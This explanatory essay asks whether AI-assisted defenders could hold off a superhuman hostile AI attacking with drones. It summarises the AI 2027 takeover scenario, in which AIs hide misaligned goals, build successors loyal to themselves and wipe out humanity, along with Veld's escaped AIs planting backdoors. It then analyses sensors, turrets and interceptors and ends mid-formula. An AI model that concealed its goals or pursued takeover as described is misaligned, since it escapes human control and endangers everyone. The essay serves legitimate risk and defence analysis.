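# Could defenders with their own AI hold off a superhuman AI attacking with drones?

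## The assumption that only the attacker has capable AI

Armies use cheap drones to find targets, drop explosives and crash into vehicles and buildings. Defenders counter them with radars, cameras, guns, jammers and other drones. Writers on AI risk also discuss drones as weapons of an AI system that has stopped serving the people who built it. Whether people could hold off such an attacker depends a good deal on whether they would have capable AI of their own.

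Many accounts of AI catastrophe don't consider whether defenders with their own AI could hold off an attack, because they assume that only the attacker has capable AI. The best-known recent example is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025.

### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. One of them, Agent-4, ends up with goals that differ from its makers' and hides this. Researchers find warning signs, but in the "race" branch an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. By the end of 2028, special industrial zones in the United States and China, with AI doing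 the planning, produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 both countries own swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and flocks of bird-sized drones that hunt the insects. The two governments then agree to stop the build-up and replace their AIs with a joint successor called Consensus-1. Both national AIs were hostile all along, so Consensus-1 inherits their goals. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed to almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

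In *AI 2027*, the drones only kill the survivors of the initial attack, and nobody shoots back at them. The bird-sized counter-drones of 2029 are presumably also under Consensus-1's control by then. *AI 2027* doesn't put much weight on the choice of weapon. Co-author Eli Lifland, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), called the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to hostile AIs that run everything. He dated the point of no return to late 2027, more than two years before the attack, and put the chance that such an AI would kill every human at under 50%.

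### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, criticized this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He leaves the debate about dates to others and objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own premises, since even its bad branch has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

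Most of his worked examples concern disease. He roughly guesses that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne infection by a factor of 4, instant notice to infected people by a factor of 3, and a mild boost to the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. The same reasoning applies to drones. Three layers of defence that each stop half of the attackers let only one in eight through, provided the layers fail independently. However, a clever attacker would look for one trick that defeats all three.

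Buterin writes very little about drones themselves. He grants that his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones. He asserts that such drones could not deliver a sudden, clean victory, and that it is intuitively clearer how to defend against them with similar means, but he gives no argument for either claim. He names three conditions that any of these defences would need. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, including security against drones, and must not be controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

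Kokotajlo (2025) answered on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceding that a messy war now seemed more likely to him than a clean strike, and that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular plan of attack if it prepared carefully. He doubted that a defender six months behind could hold out, which other commenters disputed. His main reply was that the race ending contains no friendly rival, because nobody in it works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar point earlier in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, arguing that spreading AI across many companies and governments creates no balance of power if the AIs coordinate with each other against humans.

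Neither reply defeats the conditional form of Buterin's claim, which is that defenders could hold off drones if some of their AI does work for them. Buterin has an intuition that this is true, and Kokotajlo suspects that the side with the better AI would find a way around the defenses, but nobody in the exchange analyzes the question in detail.

### Four kinds of AI

A *superhuman attacker* is a hostile AI that plans, designs and directs forces better than the best human teams, and acts on its own goals. It can be worse than humans at other tasks, unlike the "artificial superintelligence" of AI 2027, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Lifland's threshold for "much better" is a gap over the best human twice as large as the best human's gap over the median human.

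The attacking AI's advantage might also come from running many copies rather than from greater intelligence. Cold Takes assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The same amount of computing used for training could then provide 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of AI work, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The inputs are guesses about the mid-2030s, and the copies would still need to obtain drones.

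*Defensive AI* means any AI working for the human side, from an aiming program to a general model that can hold a conversation and write code. *Narrow AI* means a system built for one task, such as tracking or aiming, with no general planning ability. An *aligned AI* reliably pursues what its legitimate operators intend. Kokotajlo's reply applies most strongly to general models, because an aiming program makes no plans of its own, though someone could tamper with it.

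### One drone, step by step

Shooting down a drone takes a sequence of steps called the *engagement chain*. If a single attack drone flies straight towards a power station at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), and the station's radar first detects it 5 kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds before it arrives. These are round figures for illustration.

Defenders first detect an object when a radar echo, a sound or a few pixels in a camera image stand out from the background, which shows little more than that something is there. They use several readings in a row to form a *track*, a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. Where one sensor is too poor or too easy to fool, *sensor fusion* combines readings from radars, cameras and microphones into one set of tracks. Then a person or a program has to identify the object, which might be a hostile drone, a friendly one or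 a large bird.

Next the defenders pick a weapon, which is easy against one drone. Against a hundred drones, with twenty weapons of different kinds, they have to choose which weapon engages which target to minimize the damage. This is called the *weapon-target assignment* problem.

A gun needs *fire control*, the computation and machinery that aim it so that its shot meets the target. A shell that averages 1,000 metres per second takes one second to travel a kilometre. A drone crossing the line of fire at 50 metres per second moves 50 metres in that time, so the gun has to aim 50 metres ahead of it. If the tracked speed is off by 2 metres per second, the shell misses by 2 metres, which is more than the width of many small drones. An *interceptor drone*, built to destroy other drones in flight, can correct its course on the way, and automatic steering, called *terminal guidance*, takes over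 just before impact. After either kind of attempt, somebody must check whether the target was hit, because an unnoticed miss wastes the time left for a second try.

If everything before launch takes 20 seconds, the drone is 4 kilometres away when the interceptor takes off. An interceptor flying towards it at 80 metres per second closes the distance at 130 metres per second, so the two meet after about 31 seconds, roughly 2.5 kilometres from the station. If AI cuts the 20 seconds to 2, they meet about 3 kilometres from the station. Saving 18 seconds before launch therefore moves the meeting point out by some 550 metres. The drone takes about 11 seconds to fly that distance, which the defenders can use for another attempt.

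Faster decisions help, but they don't shorten the interceptor's flight, which takes longer than all the decision-making. If the drone comes in low behind a ridge and the radar first detects it 1 kilometre away, the defenders have 20 seconds in total. A defence that needs 20 seconds to launch an interceptor will then fail even if every step works perfectly.

### Three gaps on three clocks

A faster interceptor would shorten the flight time, but defenders would have to design and build it before the engagement, no matter how clever they are once it begins. It is therefore misleading to speak of a single gap between a superhuman attacker and its human opponents.

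Within one engagement, the gap between attacker and defender is measured in seconds. The defenders must complete their kill chain, from detection to interception, before the drone arrives, which is harder when many drones arrive together.

Over weeks to months, the two sides compete on design. The attacker introduces a drone that flies lower, resists jamming or looks like a bird on radar. The defenders must then complete the *design loop*, in which they identify the new threat and design, test, produce and field a response. A gun that reliably shot down last spring's drone may be useless against the new one. If the attacker changes its designs faster than the defenders can respond, the defenders will always be equipped for the previous attack.

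Over months to years, the gap between attacker and defender is in the AI itself and in the industry behind it. The *lead* is the number of months by which one side's best AI is ahead of the other's. The outcome of AI 2027 depends on this gap. AI 2027 estimates that the robot economy of 2028 could double in about a year even without trading with the human economy. An attacker with factories like that could send more drones than the defenders have interceptors. The attacker doesn't need to own the factories. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by Steven Veld, many governments voluntarily put an escaped AI in charge of targeting for their drone swarms, and it hides backdoors in other governments' military software.

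A defender can close any one of these gaps and still lose because of another. Even with perfect aim, it can't shoot down drones once it runs out of ammunition, and a larger stockpile doesn't help if its sensors can't detect the drones.

### What would count as holding off the attack

The defenders' most ambitious aim is to win, which means destroying the attacking force and taking away the attacker's means of trying again. A more modest aim is to survive, with enough people, power stations and food supplies left for society to keep going and keep resisting, perhaps after terrible losses. Buterin expects that a full-scale biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all his countermeasures in place.

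He thinks defenders could succeed with even less, because "a high probability of an attack even partially failing" would strongly discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and carrying on without attacking is worth *w*. An AI that weighs its options by expected value attacks only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *w*, so the defenders don't have to reduce *p* to zero. If the AI already has most of what it wants, with *w* at 0.9, a defence that leaves it an 80% chance of success is enough to deter it.

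I̶t̶ 

all depends on *w*, though, and *w* can change. In the race ending, as Lifland explains in the AXRP interview, the AI loses next to nothing by waiting, so it keeps building until it is extremely confident of success. Deterrence against an AI like that postpones the attack, and the delay protects people only if their defences keep growing in the meantime.

Veld describes the opposite situation, in which the human side has an aligned AI, Elara-3, with more computing power behind it, and the two hostile AIs know that they will soon fall behind. The hostile AIs put their chance of a takeover at 10%. They bargain instead of attacking, and get three-quarters of outer space between them. Veld adds in a footnote that such AIs may accept more risk than people would, because they expect to become irrelevant anyway and the prize is enormous. With *w* that close to zero, a 10% chance could be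 reason enough to attack if nobody offered a deal, and the hostile AIs in the story do keep their takeover plan ready in case the deal collapses. The 10% figure is fictional, but the story shows that Buterin's argument depends on the attacker having something to lose or something better to accept.

### What evidence there is

No superhuman attacker exists to test any of this against. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the conclusion may not hold for long.

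The evidence is indirect. Combat records show how drones and defences perform when humans direct both sides. Trials and simulations measure single steps of an engagement, such as tracking or aiming, usually with narrow AI. Comparisons between AI models roughly indicate how large a lead one developer can hold over its closest rival. Scenarios and tabletop exercises, about 25 of which informed AI 2027, record what well-informed people find plausible, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

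Some results against human opponents are better evidence than others of how a defence would perform against a superhuman AI. If human planners regularly get drones through a defence, a better planner will too. Success in stopping human planners is much weaker evidence, because a better planner may find a route or trick that they overlooked. Limits on speed, range and the number of drones available carry over best, because they apply to any attacker. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the last kilometre, whoever planned its route.

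## Detecting and tracking drones with fused sensors

Defenders have more seconds to respond if they detect a drone farther away and can keep tracking it. They can use radars, microphones, radio receivers or cameras, each of which misses drones that the others detect. Armies already use narrow AI to combine data from these sensors, so some results come from combat as well as trials.

### What each sensor measures

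A radar measures an object's distance by transmitting radio waves and timing the echo. An echo from 5 kilometres away returns after 33 millionths of a second. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, but it measures distance much better than direction. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues, 2025) tested a small commercial radar that resolves distances to 1 metre but directions only to within 2 degrees. At 800 metres, 2 degrees is 28 metres to either side. Birds also return echoes much like those of small drones, which causes false alarms.

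Microphones pick up the noise of engines and propellers without transmitting anything. A radar reveals its position whenever it transmits, and UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* recounts that Russian forces destroyed Ukrainian radars early in the war. But a microphone reading always shows a drone's past position, because sound takes almost 9 seconds to travel 3 kilometres, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 440 metres in that time. Wind and traffic can also drown out the sound completely.

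Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Several receivers together can locate the drone from slight differences in when its signal reaches each one. But a drone that steers itself, or that its pilot controls through a thin optical fibre, may emit no radio signals.

Cameras measure direction very precisely and can show what the object is. If a camera spreads 4,000 pixels across a 40-degree view, each pixel covers about 17 centimetres at a range of 1 kilometre, and a drone half a metre wide spans about three pixels. A zoom lens shows more detail but covers so little sky that the operator needs another sensor to know where to point it. A single camera doesn't measure distance, and most cameras don't work in fog. Thermal cameras work at night, and short-wave infrared cameras work day and night, according to *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025).

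### From readings to a track

To combine such different readings, the software must first put them all on the same clock and the same map. If a sensor's clock is 0.2 seconds out, a drone flying at 50 metres per second appears 10 metres from where it really is. Radio receivers that compare arrival times need far more accurate clocks, because radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. A radar mounted 1 degree off its assumed heading misplaces a drone 5 kilometres away by almost 90 metres. Dickerson and colleagues synchronised their radio receivers by GPS and converted every position into metres east, north and up from one tower.

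The software then has to match each reading to a track. It predicts where each known drone should be by now and accepts only readings close enough to a prediction. Suppose the combined error of prediction and reading is typically 30 metres in each horizontal direction. About 95% of genuine readings then fall within 73 metres of the prediction, and the software can safely throw out one that is 300 metres away. But with ten drones flying 20 metres apart, every reading fits several tracks. Sharper sensors would help more here than greater intelligence, which helps only a little because the readings don't show which drone each one came from.

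Once a reading has a track, the software updates the track, usually with a method called the Kalman filter. This takes a weighted average of the predicted position and the new reading, with more weight on whichever has the smaller expected error. The same arithmetic combines two sensors. Say a radar locates a drone with a typical error of 30 metres and a set of radio receivers locates it with a typical error of 40 metres. Each gets a weight in proportion to one over its error squared, which works out at 64% for the radar and 36% for the receivers. The combined error is 

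√(1 / (1/30² + 1/40²)) = √576 = 24 metres,

which is better than either sensor manages alone. This only works if the two errors are independent. If a faulty map shifts both readings 20 metres to the north, their average is 20 metres too far north as well.

Between readings, the filter moves the track forward at its last known velocity. A drone that swerves with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, roughly that of a falling stone, strays only 0.3 metres from this straight line in a quarter of a second. In 3.9 seconds it strays 75 metres. Those were the intervals between radar readings and between radio readings in the trial by Dickerson and colleagues, who flew one six-rotor drone along a known path at a test site and compared the sensors' estimates with its true position:

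| Method | Average error | Largest error | Share of flight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio receivers, all readings | 472 m | 4,832 m | 95% |
| Radio receivers, after discarding implausible readings | 26 m | 114 m | 58% |
| Radar, all readings | 26 m | 196 m | 100% |
| Radar, after discarding implausible readings | 21 m | 97 m | 77% |
| Radar and radio receivers combined | 22 m | 109 m | 100% |

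Fusion filled gaps in the radar data, because the receivers worked best in the part of the field where the radar was weakest, but it didn't make the average position any more accurate than the cleaned-up radar data. The test conditions also favoured the method somewhat. The drone carried a transmitter for the receivers to find and flew mostly in straight lines at a steady speed, and the researchers set the filter's weights using errors measured against the drone's true path. An error of 22 metres is small enough for pointing a camera or sending an interceptor in the right direction, but far too large for aiming a gun.

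### Weeding out false tracks

Some tracks start from noise, so the software usually waits for several readings before it reports a track. Suppose the radar detects a real drone in 80% of its scans, and noise produces a blip at any given spot in 1% of them. If the rule is three detections in five scans, a real drone passes 94% of the time, and noise at a given spot passes about once in 100,000 times. At one scan per second, the check can take 5 seconds, during which a drone moving at 50 metres per second flies 250 metres.

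The software must also classify what it detects. Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues (2025), in *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder*, trained a neural network on radar and sound recordings of four commercial drone models, plus recordings with no drone. The network correctly classified whether a drone was present in 77% of cases with radar alone, 99.9% with sound alone and 100% with both. With both inputs, it also identified the drone model correctly every time.

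Those perfect scores fell when the researchers added noise. With noise at only about 1/250 of the signal's power, the network's success at identifying the drone's model dropped from 84% to 39% with sound alone, and from 100% to 60% with both inputs. Detecting that a drone is present seems to be much more robust to noise than identifying its model, at least for this network. At the highest noise level tested, a quarter of the signal's power, the network was still right about whether a drone was present 94% of the time with both inputs and 78% with sound alone.

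Defenders also have to choose how much agreement between sensors they require. Suppose one detector catches 80% of drones, another catches 70%, and they fail independently. If either can raise the alarm alone, the pair catches 94% of drones, because both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. But their false alarms also add up, so if one raises five a day and the other three, the crew gets up to eight. If both must agree, false alarms nearly vanish, but the pair catches only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of drones.

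False alarms are a bigger problem than a classifier's accuracy suggests, because most things in the sky are harmless. Suppose 1 track in 100 is hostile and a classifier is right 99% of the time on hostile and harmless tracks alike. Out of 10,000 tracks, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Half of its alarms would be wrong, and some of them could lead a crew to fire at friendly aircraft. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would cut the 99 false alarms to about one and keep 98 of the real ones. In the middle of a mass attack, when half of all tracks are hostile, 99% of the first classifier's alarms would be right even without the second check.

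### The horizon and the weak echo

No algorithm can recover a drone whose echo never reaches the radar. Radio waves travel nearly straight while the ground curves away beneath them, so an object that flies low enough is below the radar's horizon. On smooth ground, the greatest distance at which a radar can detect an object is approximately

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *d* is in kilometres and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, with an allowance for the slight bending of radio waves in air. An antenna on a 16-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 100 metres out to 4.12 × (4 + 10) = 58 kilometres. If the drone comes down to 9 metres, this shrinks to 29 kilometres, and its warning time at 50 metres per second falls from 19 minutes to under 10. Hills, trees and buildings can shorten it much further.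 The defenders can raise the antenna instead. From a balloon at 400 metres, it could detect the low drone at 95 kilometres, if the echo were strong enough.

Small drones often return an echo too weak for radar to detect at long range. A radar's waves spread out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the range at which a radar can detect a given drone takes 16 times the power, or an equivalent improvement in the antenna or receiver. Engineers express how strongly an object reflects radar as an area, and Dickerson and colleagues measured an average of 0.12 square metres for their drone. A radar that can just detect a 1-square-metre object at 10 kilometres would detect this drone at about 5.9 kilometres. The measured values ran from 0.0066 to 0.549 square metres, partly because the drone kept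 turning different sides to the radar, and that variation changes the detection range by a factor of three.

Better software can pick a fainter radar echo out of the noise, but this adds little range because the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. An algorithm that can detect a drone from half the signal extends the range by only 19%.

### Ukraine's acoustic network

The horizon limits each sensor separately, so defenders can get around it by putting many sensors along the drone's path. Ukraine has done this with microphones, in a network called Sky Fortress. *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in the US Army's air defence journal, describes the early version. Each unit was a box holding an ordinary Android phone, with a dish the size of a satellite TV dish to focus sound onto a microphone. The developers mounted the boxes on mobile phone masts. Machine-learning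 software picks out the sound of a drone or missile, and soldiers with machine guns on pickup trucks drive to meet it. *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá. Zvook hledá jejich zvukovou stopu pomocí mikrofonů* (Centrum.cz) explains that when several stations in Zvook, a smaller sister network, record the same sound at slightly different times, the network can calculate the target's direction, speed and approximate height.

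The network had almost 10,000 sensors in July 2024, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). UNITED24 Media later reported 14,000 sensors at $400 to $1,000 each, or about $6 million to $14 million in total. It also reported that there is NATO funding for 15,000 newer sensors, some of which will replace old equipment, and that Ukraine tracks 20% of incoming targets by sound alone.

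The best-known result comes from US General James Hecker. Militarnyi's *US General discussed the work of the Ukrainian acoustic drone detection system* reports him saying that the network tracked all 84 drones in one attack and that gun crews shot down 80 of them, or 95%. Hecker was promoting the system and presumably chose a favourable example. That rate is clearly not normal. On 20 February 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down 87 of 160 drones and decoys, though some of the other 73 may have been decoys that crashed or flew off course.

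The network's coverage may be less complete than claimed. Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* cites a NATO official as saying that Ukraine covers its whole territory below 1,000 metres for less than €50 million. Ukraine has an area of about 600,000 square kilometres, so 14,000 evenly spaced sensors would have 43 square kilometres each. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* gives a range of up to 5 kilometres for drones. At that range, an average spot would be within reach of nearly two sensors, which is enough to detect a drone but usually too few to locate it by timing. With a range of 3 kilometres, at least a third of the country would have no coverage. Zhang's (2026) *在战场需求的强力牵引之下，声学探测网络技术“重获新生”*, a Chinese military newspaper article, gives that shorter range for FENEK, another Ukrainian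 system, against the Russian attack drones known as Shaheds. Topwar's *Есть чему научиться у врага*, from a Russian pro-war site that is not a neutral source, cites the manufacturer of Zvook for a range of only 150 to 450 metres. Sensors can be placed closer together along the drones' usual routes, but that leaves fewer for the rest of the country.

Davis writes that the sound classifier was right only half the time at first and eventually reached a false positive rate of zero. He doesn't say how many harmless sounds it had to reject. If it rejected 1,000 without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If 14,000 sensors each classify one sound a minute, that makes 20 million classifications a day, and one mistake in a million would mean 20 false alarms a day. A passing motorcycle doesn't cross the country at 180 kilometres an hour, so comparing neighbouring sensors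 should remove most of these false alarms.

Detecting aircraft by sound is a century-old idea. According to Zhang, French listening devices in the First World War could detect aircraft 7 to 8 kilometres away and give their direction to within 2 or 3 degrees. It isn't clear that modern microphones do better, but AI can do the listening, so Ukraine doesn't need 14,000 trained people awake all night. This kind of detection works only where the defenders hold the ground, because they can't hang microphones on phone masts at sea or behind enemy lines.

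### Trials outside Ukraine

Other countries are now copying the network. Russia's Ushkuynik research centre announced in September 2026 that it would mass-produce its own acoustic system. Lithuania began piloting Sky Fortress in October, and its defence ministry still has to test how well the system recognises low-flying drones there, according to tv3.lt's *Ministerija*. After Iranian attacks destroyed aircraft at an air base in Saudi Arabia, the US military installed Sky Map there, according to The Citizen's *US turns to Ukrainian counter-drone tech after Iran attacks*. Sky Map is the software that displays the network's tracks together with radar data.

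Much of the work in recent trials has gone into making equipment from different companies exchange data. Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* describes an exercise in Latvia in August 2026, where 650 people from 24 countries linked sensors, jammers and command systems through a shared data format called SAPIENT. SAPIENT had connected more than 70 systems in earlier trials. *Integrated counter-UAS defense demonstrated at U.S. Army exercise* (Daigle, 2026) reports, based on the company Picogrid's own account, that Picogrid needed several weeks to connect sensors from five makers for a US Army test in California. A capable general AI could probably write such connecting software much faster.

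These accounts show that the connections work, but they give no detection or false alarm rates. The same is true of a spring 2026 test by AFRICOM, the US military command for Africa. Its cameras and other sensors tracked several coordinated drones at once and responded faster than in an earlier test, but AFRICOM did not publish how much faster. *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that an officer there judged drones to be "a couple of steps ahead" of countermeasures.

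### How a cleverer attacker would deceive the sensors

An attacker who knows the defenders' rule for combining sensors can exploit it, whichever rule they use. Under an "either" rule, where any one sensor can raise the alarm, a decoy can waste the defenders' attention by fooling a single sensor. A "both" rule requires two kinds of sensor to agree, so a real drone can avoid detection by evading one of them. In the earlier example, suppose the detector that catches 70% is a radio receiver and the attacker's drones stop transmitting. The hit rate drops from 94% to 80% under the "either" rule and from 56% to zero under the "both" rule. Better software can avoid fixed rules by weighing each reading according to how reliable that sensor is in current conditions, but the defenders must first notice that conditions have changed.

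Fusion works well against decoys that imitate only one property of a drone, such as a reflector that returns a large radar echo but makes no sound. It does little against a cheap drone without a warhead, because the engine, echo and flight path are all real, and none of the four kinds of sensor can usually detect whether there are explosives inside. The defenders then have to use a shot on it or risk letting an armed drone through.

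Classifiers learn from examples, so they may also fail to recognize unfamiliar drones. When Russian forces altered the sound of their drones, the accuracy of Ukraine's classifier fell by only 3%, according to Davis, and retraining on a few recordings of the new sound restored it. But the Russians had modified a drone the classifier could already recognize. A superhuman attacker could design one that sounds quite different, test it in private against similar sensors, and keep it back for a single large attack, in which case retraining might come too late.

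Defenders could train their classifiers on simulated drones that nobody has built yet, though it is unknown whether this would work against an attacker that is better at designing drones. They could also treat every unidentified drone as hostile. The noise tests by Ganganath and colleagues suggest that detection would still work after changes that make recognition fail, so this policy would catch more of the unfamiliar drones, but it would also bring back the false alarms.

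A good planner would also look for routes that few sensors cover. Evenly spaced sensors with a range of 3 kilometres leave many such routes, and an attacker could map them by sending cheap drones and recording which ones the defenders react to. Microphones are easy to move and give off no signal, so defenders can keep the attacker's map out of date by relocating them. However, if the attacker broke into the shared data network, it could add or delete tracks without flying any drones.

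Varied sensors protect most durably, because hiding from one kind often makes a drone worse in some other way. Flying low avoids the radar but brings the drone closer to the microphones. A drone that transmits nothing has to navigate by itself, and any drone makes noise because it must push air down to stay up. Adding a third independent sensor that catches 60% of drones would bring the hit rate against the silent-radio attack back up from 80% to 92%. That figure holds only if the remaining sensors fail independently, and a superhuman attacker would look for a combination of night, weather and route that makes them all fail together. Researchers at the University of Alaska Fairbanks are working on another kind of sensor, which pairs microphones with seismometers to pick up the tremor that an aircraft's sound causes in the ground, according to Alaska Native News' *Project will use air pressure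 waves to remotely detect vehicles, aircraft*.

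## Aiming guns and guiding interceptors by AI

Fused radar and radio tracks are too rough for aiming a gun, so a gun needs more precise measurements of its own and a quick calculation before each shot. An interceptor drone can correct for a rough track during its flight.

### Calculating a single shot

Suppose a drone crosses the line of fire at 500 km/h (139 metres per second), 1,000 metres from a heavy machine gun whose bullets average 700 metres per second over that distance. The bullet needs 1,000 / 700 = 1.43 seconds, in which the drone flies 198 metres. But a point 198 metres further along the drone's path is slightly farther from the gun. The bullet needs 1.46 seconds to get there, and by then the drone has flown 202 metres. One more round of the same calculation moves the aim point by only 15 centimetres. For a drone flying straight across, the exact flight time is

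*t* = *r* / √(*s*² − *v*²),

where *r* is the distance, *s* the bullet's average speed and *v* the drone's speed. The computer then aims about 10 metres high, because the bullet falls that far in 1.46 seconds, and allows for wind.

For a shot to land within a metre of the drone, the computer has to know the drone's speed to within 0.7 metres per second. Errors in distance matter much less. LB.ua's *Anti-aircraft machine gun battalion in Sumy Region receives batch of robotic turrets* quotes a Ukrainian serviceman who says his turret's laser measures distance to within 20–50 centimetres. An error of 50 centimetres shifts the aim point by only 10 centimetres. The computer has to work out the drone's speed across the view from camera pictures. If each pixel covers 17 centimetres at that distance, two pictures taken 0.2 seconds apart give the speed to within about 1.2 metres per second, so the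 shot could miss by almost 2 metres. Averaging pictures over a full second makes the error much smaller but leaves less time to fire.

Motors then have to point the barrel in the direction the computer has calculated. In Kabachynskyi's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, an engineer says that a millimetre of slack in the mechanism can throw the shot off by several dozen metres. That is plausible if the slack is close to the pivot, since a millimetre of slack 5 centimetres from the pivot shifts the aim by 20 metres at a range of 1 kilometre. Recoil also shakes the mount, and a gun on a moving vehicle has to correct for the vehicle's motion. The US Army successfully tested software for this in 2026, according to *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* (Sampson, 2026).

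A gunner or camera can track a missed first burst and correct the aim, but only once the bullets have reached the drone's distance. The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) quotes a gunner who has about five seconds to engage a drone and finds firing easy but the calculations hard. At 1 kilometre, five seconds allows only three bursts, even if each correction is instant. A computer's main advantage is that its first burst is already close to the drone.

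### Why a weaving drone is hard to hit

All of this assumes that the drone keeps the same course and speed. If it swerves with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared as the gun fires, it ends up more than 10 metres from the predicted point 1.46 seconds later. A smarter AI can't fix this, because the drone hasn't turned yet when the bullet leaves the barrel. A superhuman attacker could make its drones weave at random to exploit this, though weaving would slow them down and use more fuel.

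The defenders can respond by spreading their fire over the whole area where the drone might be. A heavy machine gun fires perhaps 45 bullets in five seconds. If the drone presents 2 square metres to the gun and could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10.6 metres, each bullet has a 0.6% chance of hitting, and the burst has a 23% chance of hitting at least once. At 500 metres the bullet's flight time is half as long, so the circle's radius is a quarter as large. Each bullet then has a 9% chance, and the burst is almost certain to hit. Moving the gun closer to the drone's path helps more here than any improvement in the software.

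### AI turrets in combat

Automatic fire control is older than modern AI. The American Phalanx, a six-ton naval gun that went into production in 1978, could already detect, track and engage targets by itself, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones*. Such guns have since become cheaper. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret, costs about $150,000 and uses an ordinary heavy machine gun. A radar directs the turret toward a drone, a camera finds the drone, and software tracks it, calculates how far ahead of it to aim, and points the gun.

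Kabachynskyi reported in May 2025 that one prototype turret had shot down four Shaheds. By June the count was at least six, according to an officer's statement to Business Insider cited by DroneXL (2025). In August 2026 a battalion in the Sumy region received a batch worth 40 million hryvnias (roughly $900,000), enough for six turrets at the quoted price. On 5 October, a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force claimed that the turrets had shot down their first jet-powered drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*.

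Another turret came from a company in Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme. More than ten units were using it by 9 May 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026). The turret finds a drone, predicts its path and aims by itself, then fires once the operator presses a button. It can also hit drones controlled through an optical fibre, which jammers can't stop.

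These claims come from the developers, the Ukrainian military and UNITED24, a state fundraising platform that helps pay for Sky Sentinel. They show that the turrets can work, but they don't include how many drones the turrets fired at and missed, so the turrets' hit rate can't be compared with human gunners'.

The turrets also have a short range. The Air Force spokesman put it at about 1 kilometre in favourable conditions, according to Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*, while Kyiv Post gives 1.5 kilometres for the gun itself. Some jet-powered drones cruise at altitudes of 5 to 6 kilometres, so a turret can hit them only when they come down. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also lists bad weather as a weakness.

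Kyiv had 12 turrets in October 2026. Each covers a radius of 1 kilometre, so together they covered at most 38 square kilometres, or less than 5% of the city. The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets, but that many would protect only a few important sites. Putting all of Kyiv within range of at least one turret would take about 320 turrets and cost roughly $48 million. This seems affordable for a capital city, but it wouldn't stop drones from attacking targets outside the city.

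### How an interceptor drone finds its target

The crew of an interceptor first gets the target's rough position and heading, usually from radar. The pilot then flies the interceptor towards the target while watching live video. In the final part of the chase, the interceptor's own camera has to pick up the target. SkyFall, a large Ukrainian drone maker, says its AI module can do this from up to 1 kilometre away, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *SkyFall представила дрон P1-SUN JetKiller*.

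Once the camera has locked on, terminal guidance can steer by direction alone. If two aircraft get closer while the direction from one to the other stays the same, they are going to collide. Many guided missiles use a method called proportional navigation, which turns the missile whenever that direction starts to change:

*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*,

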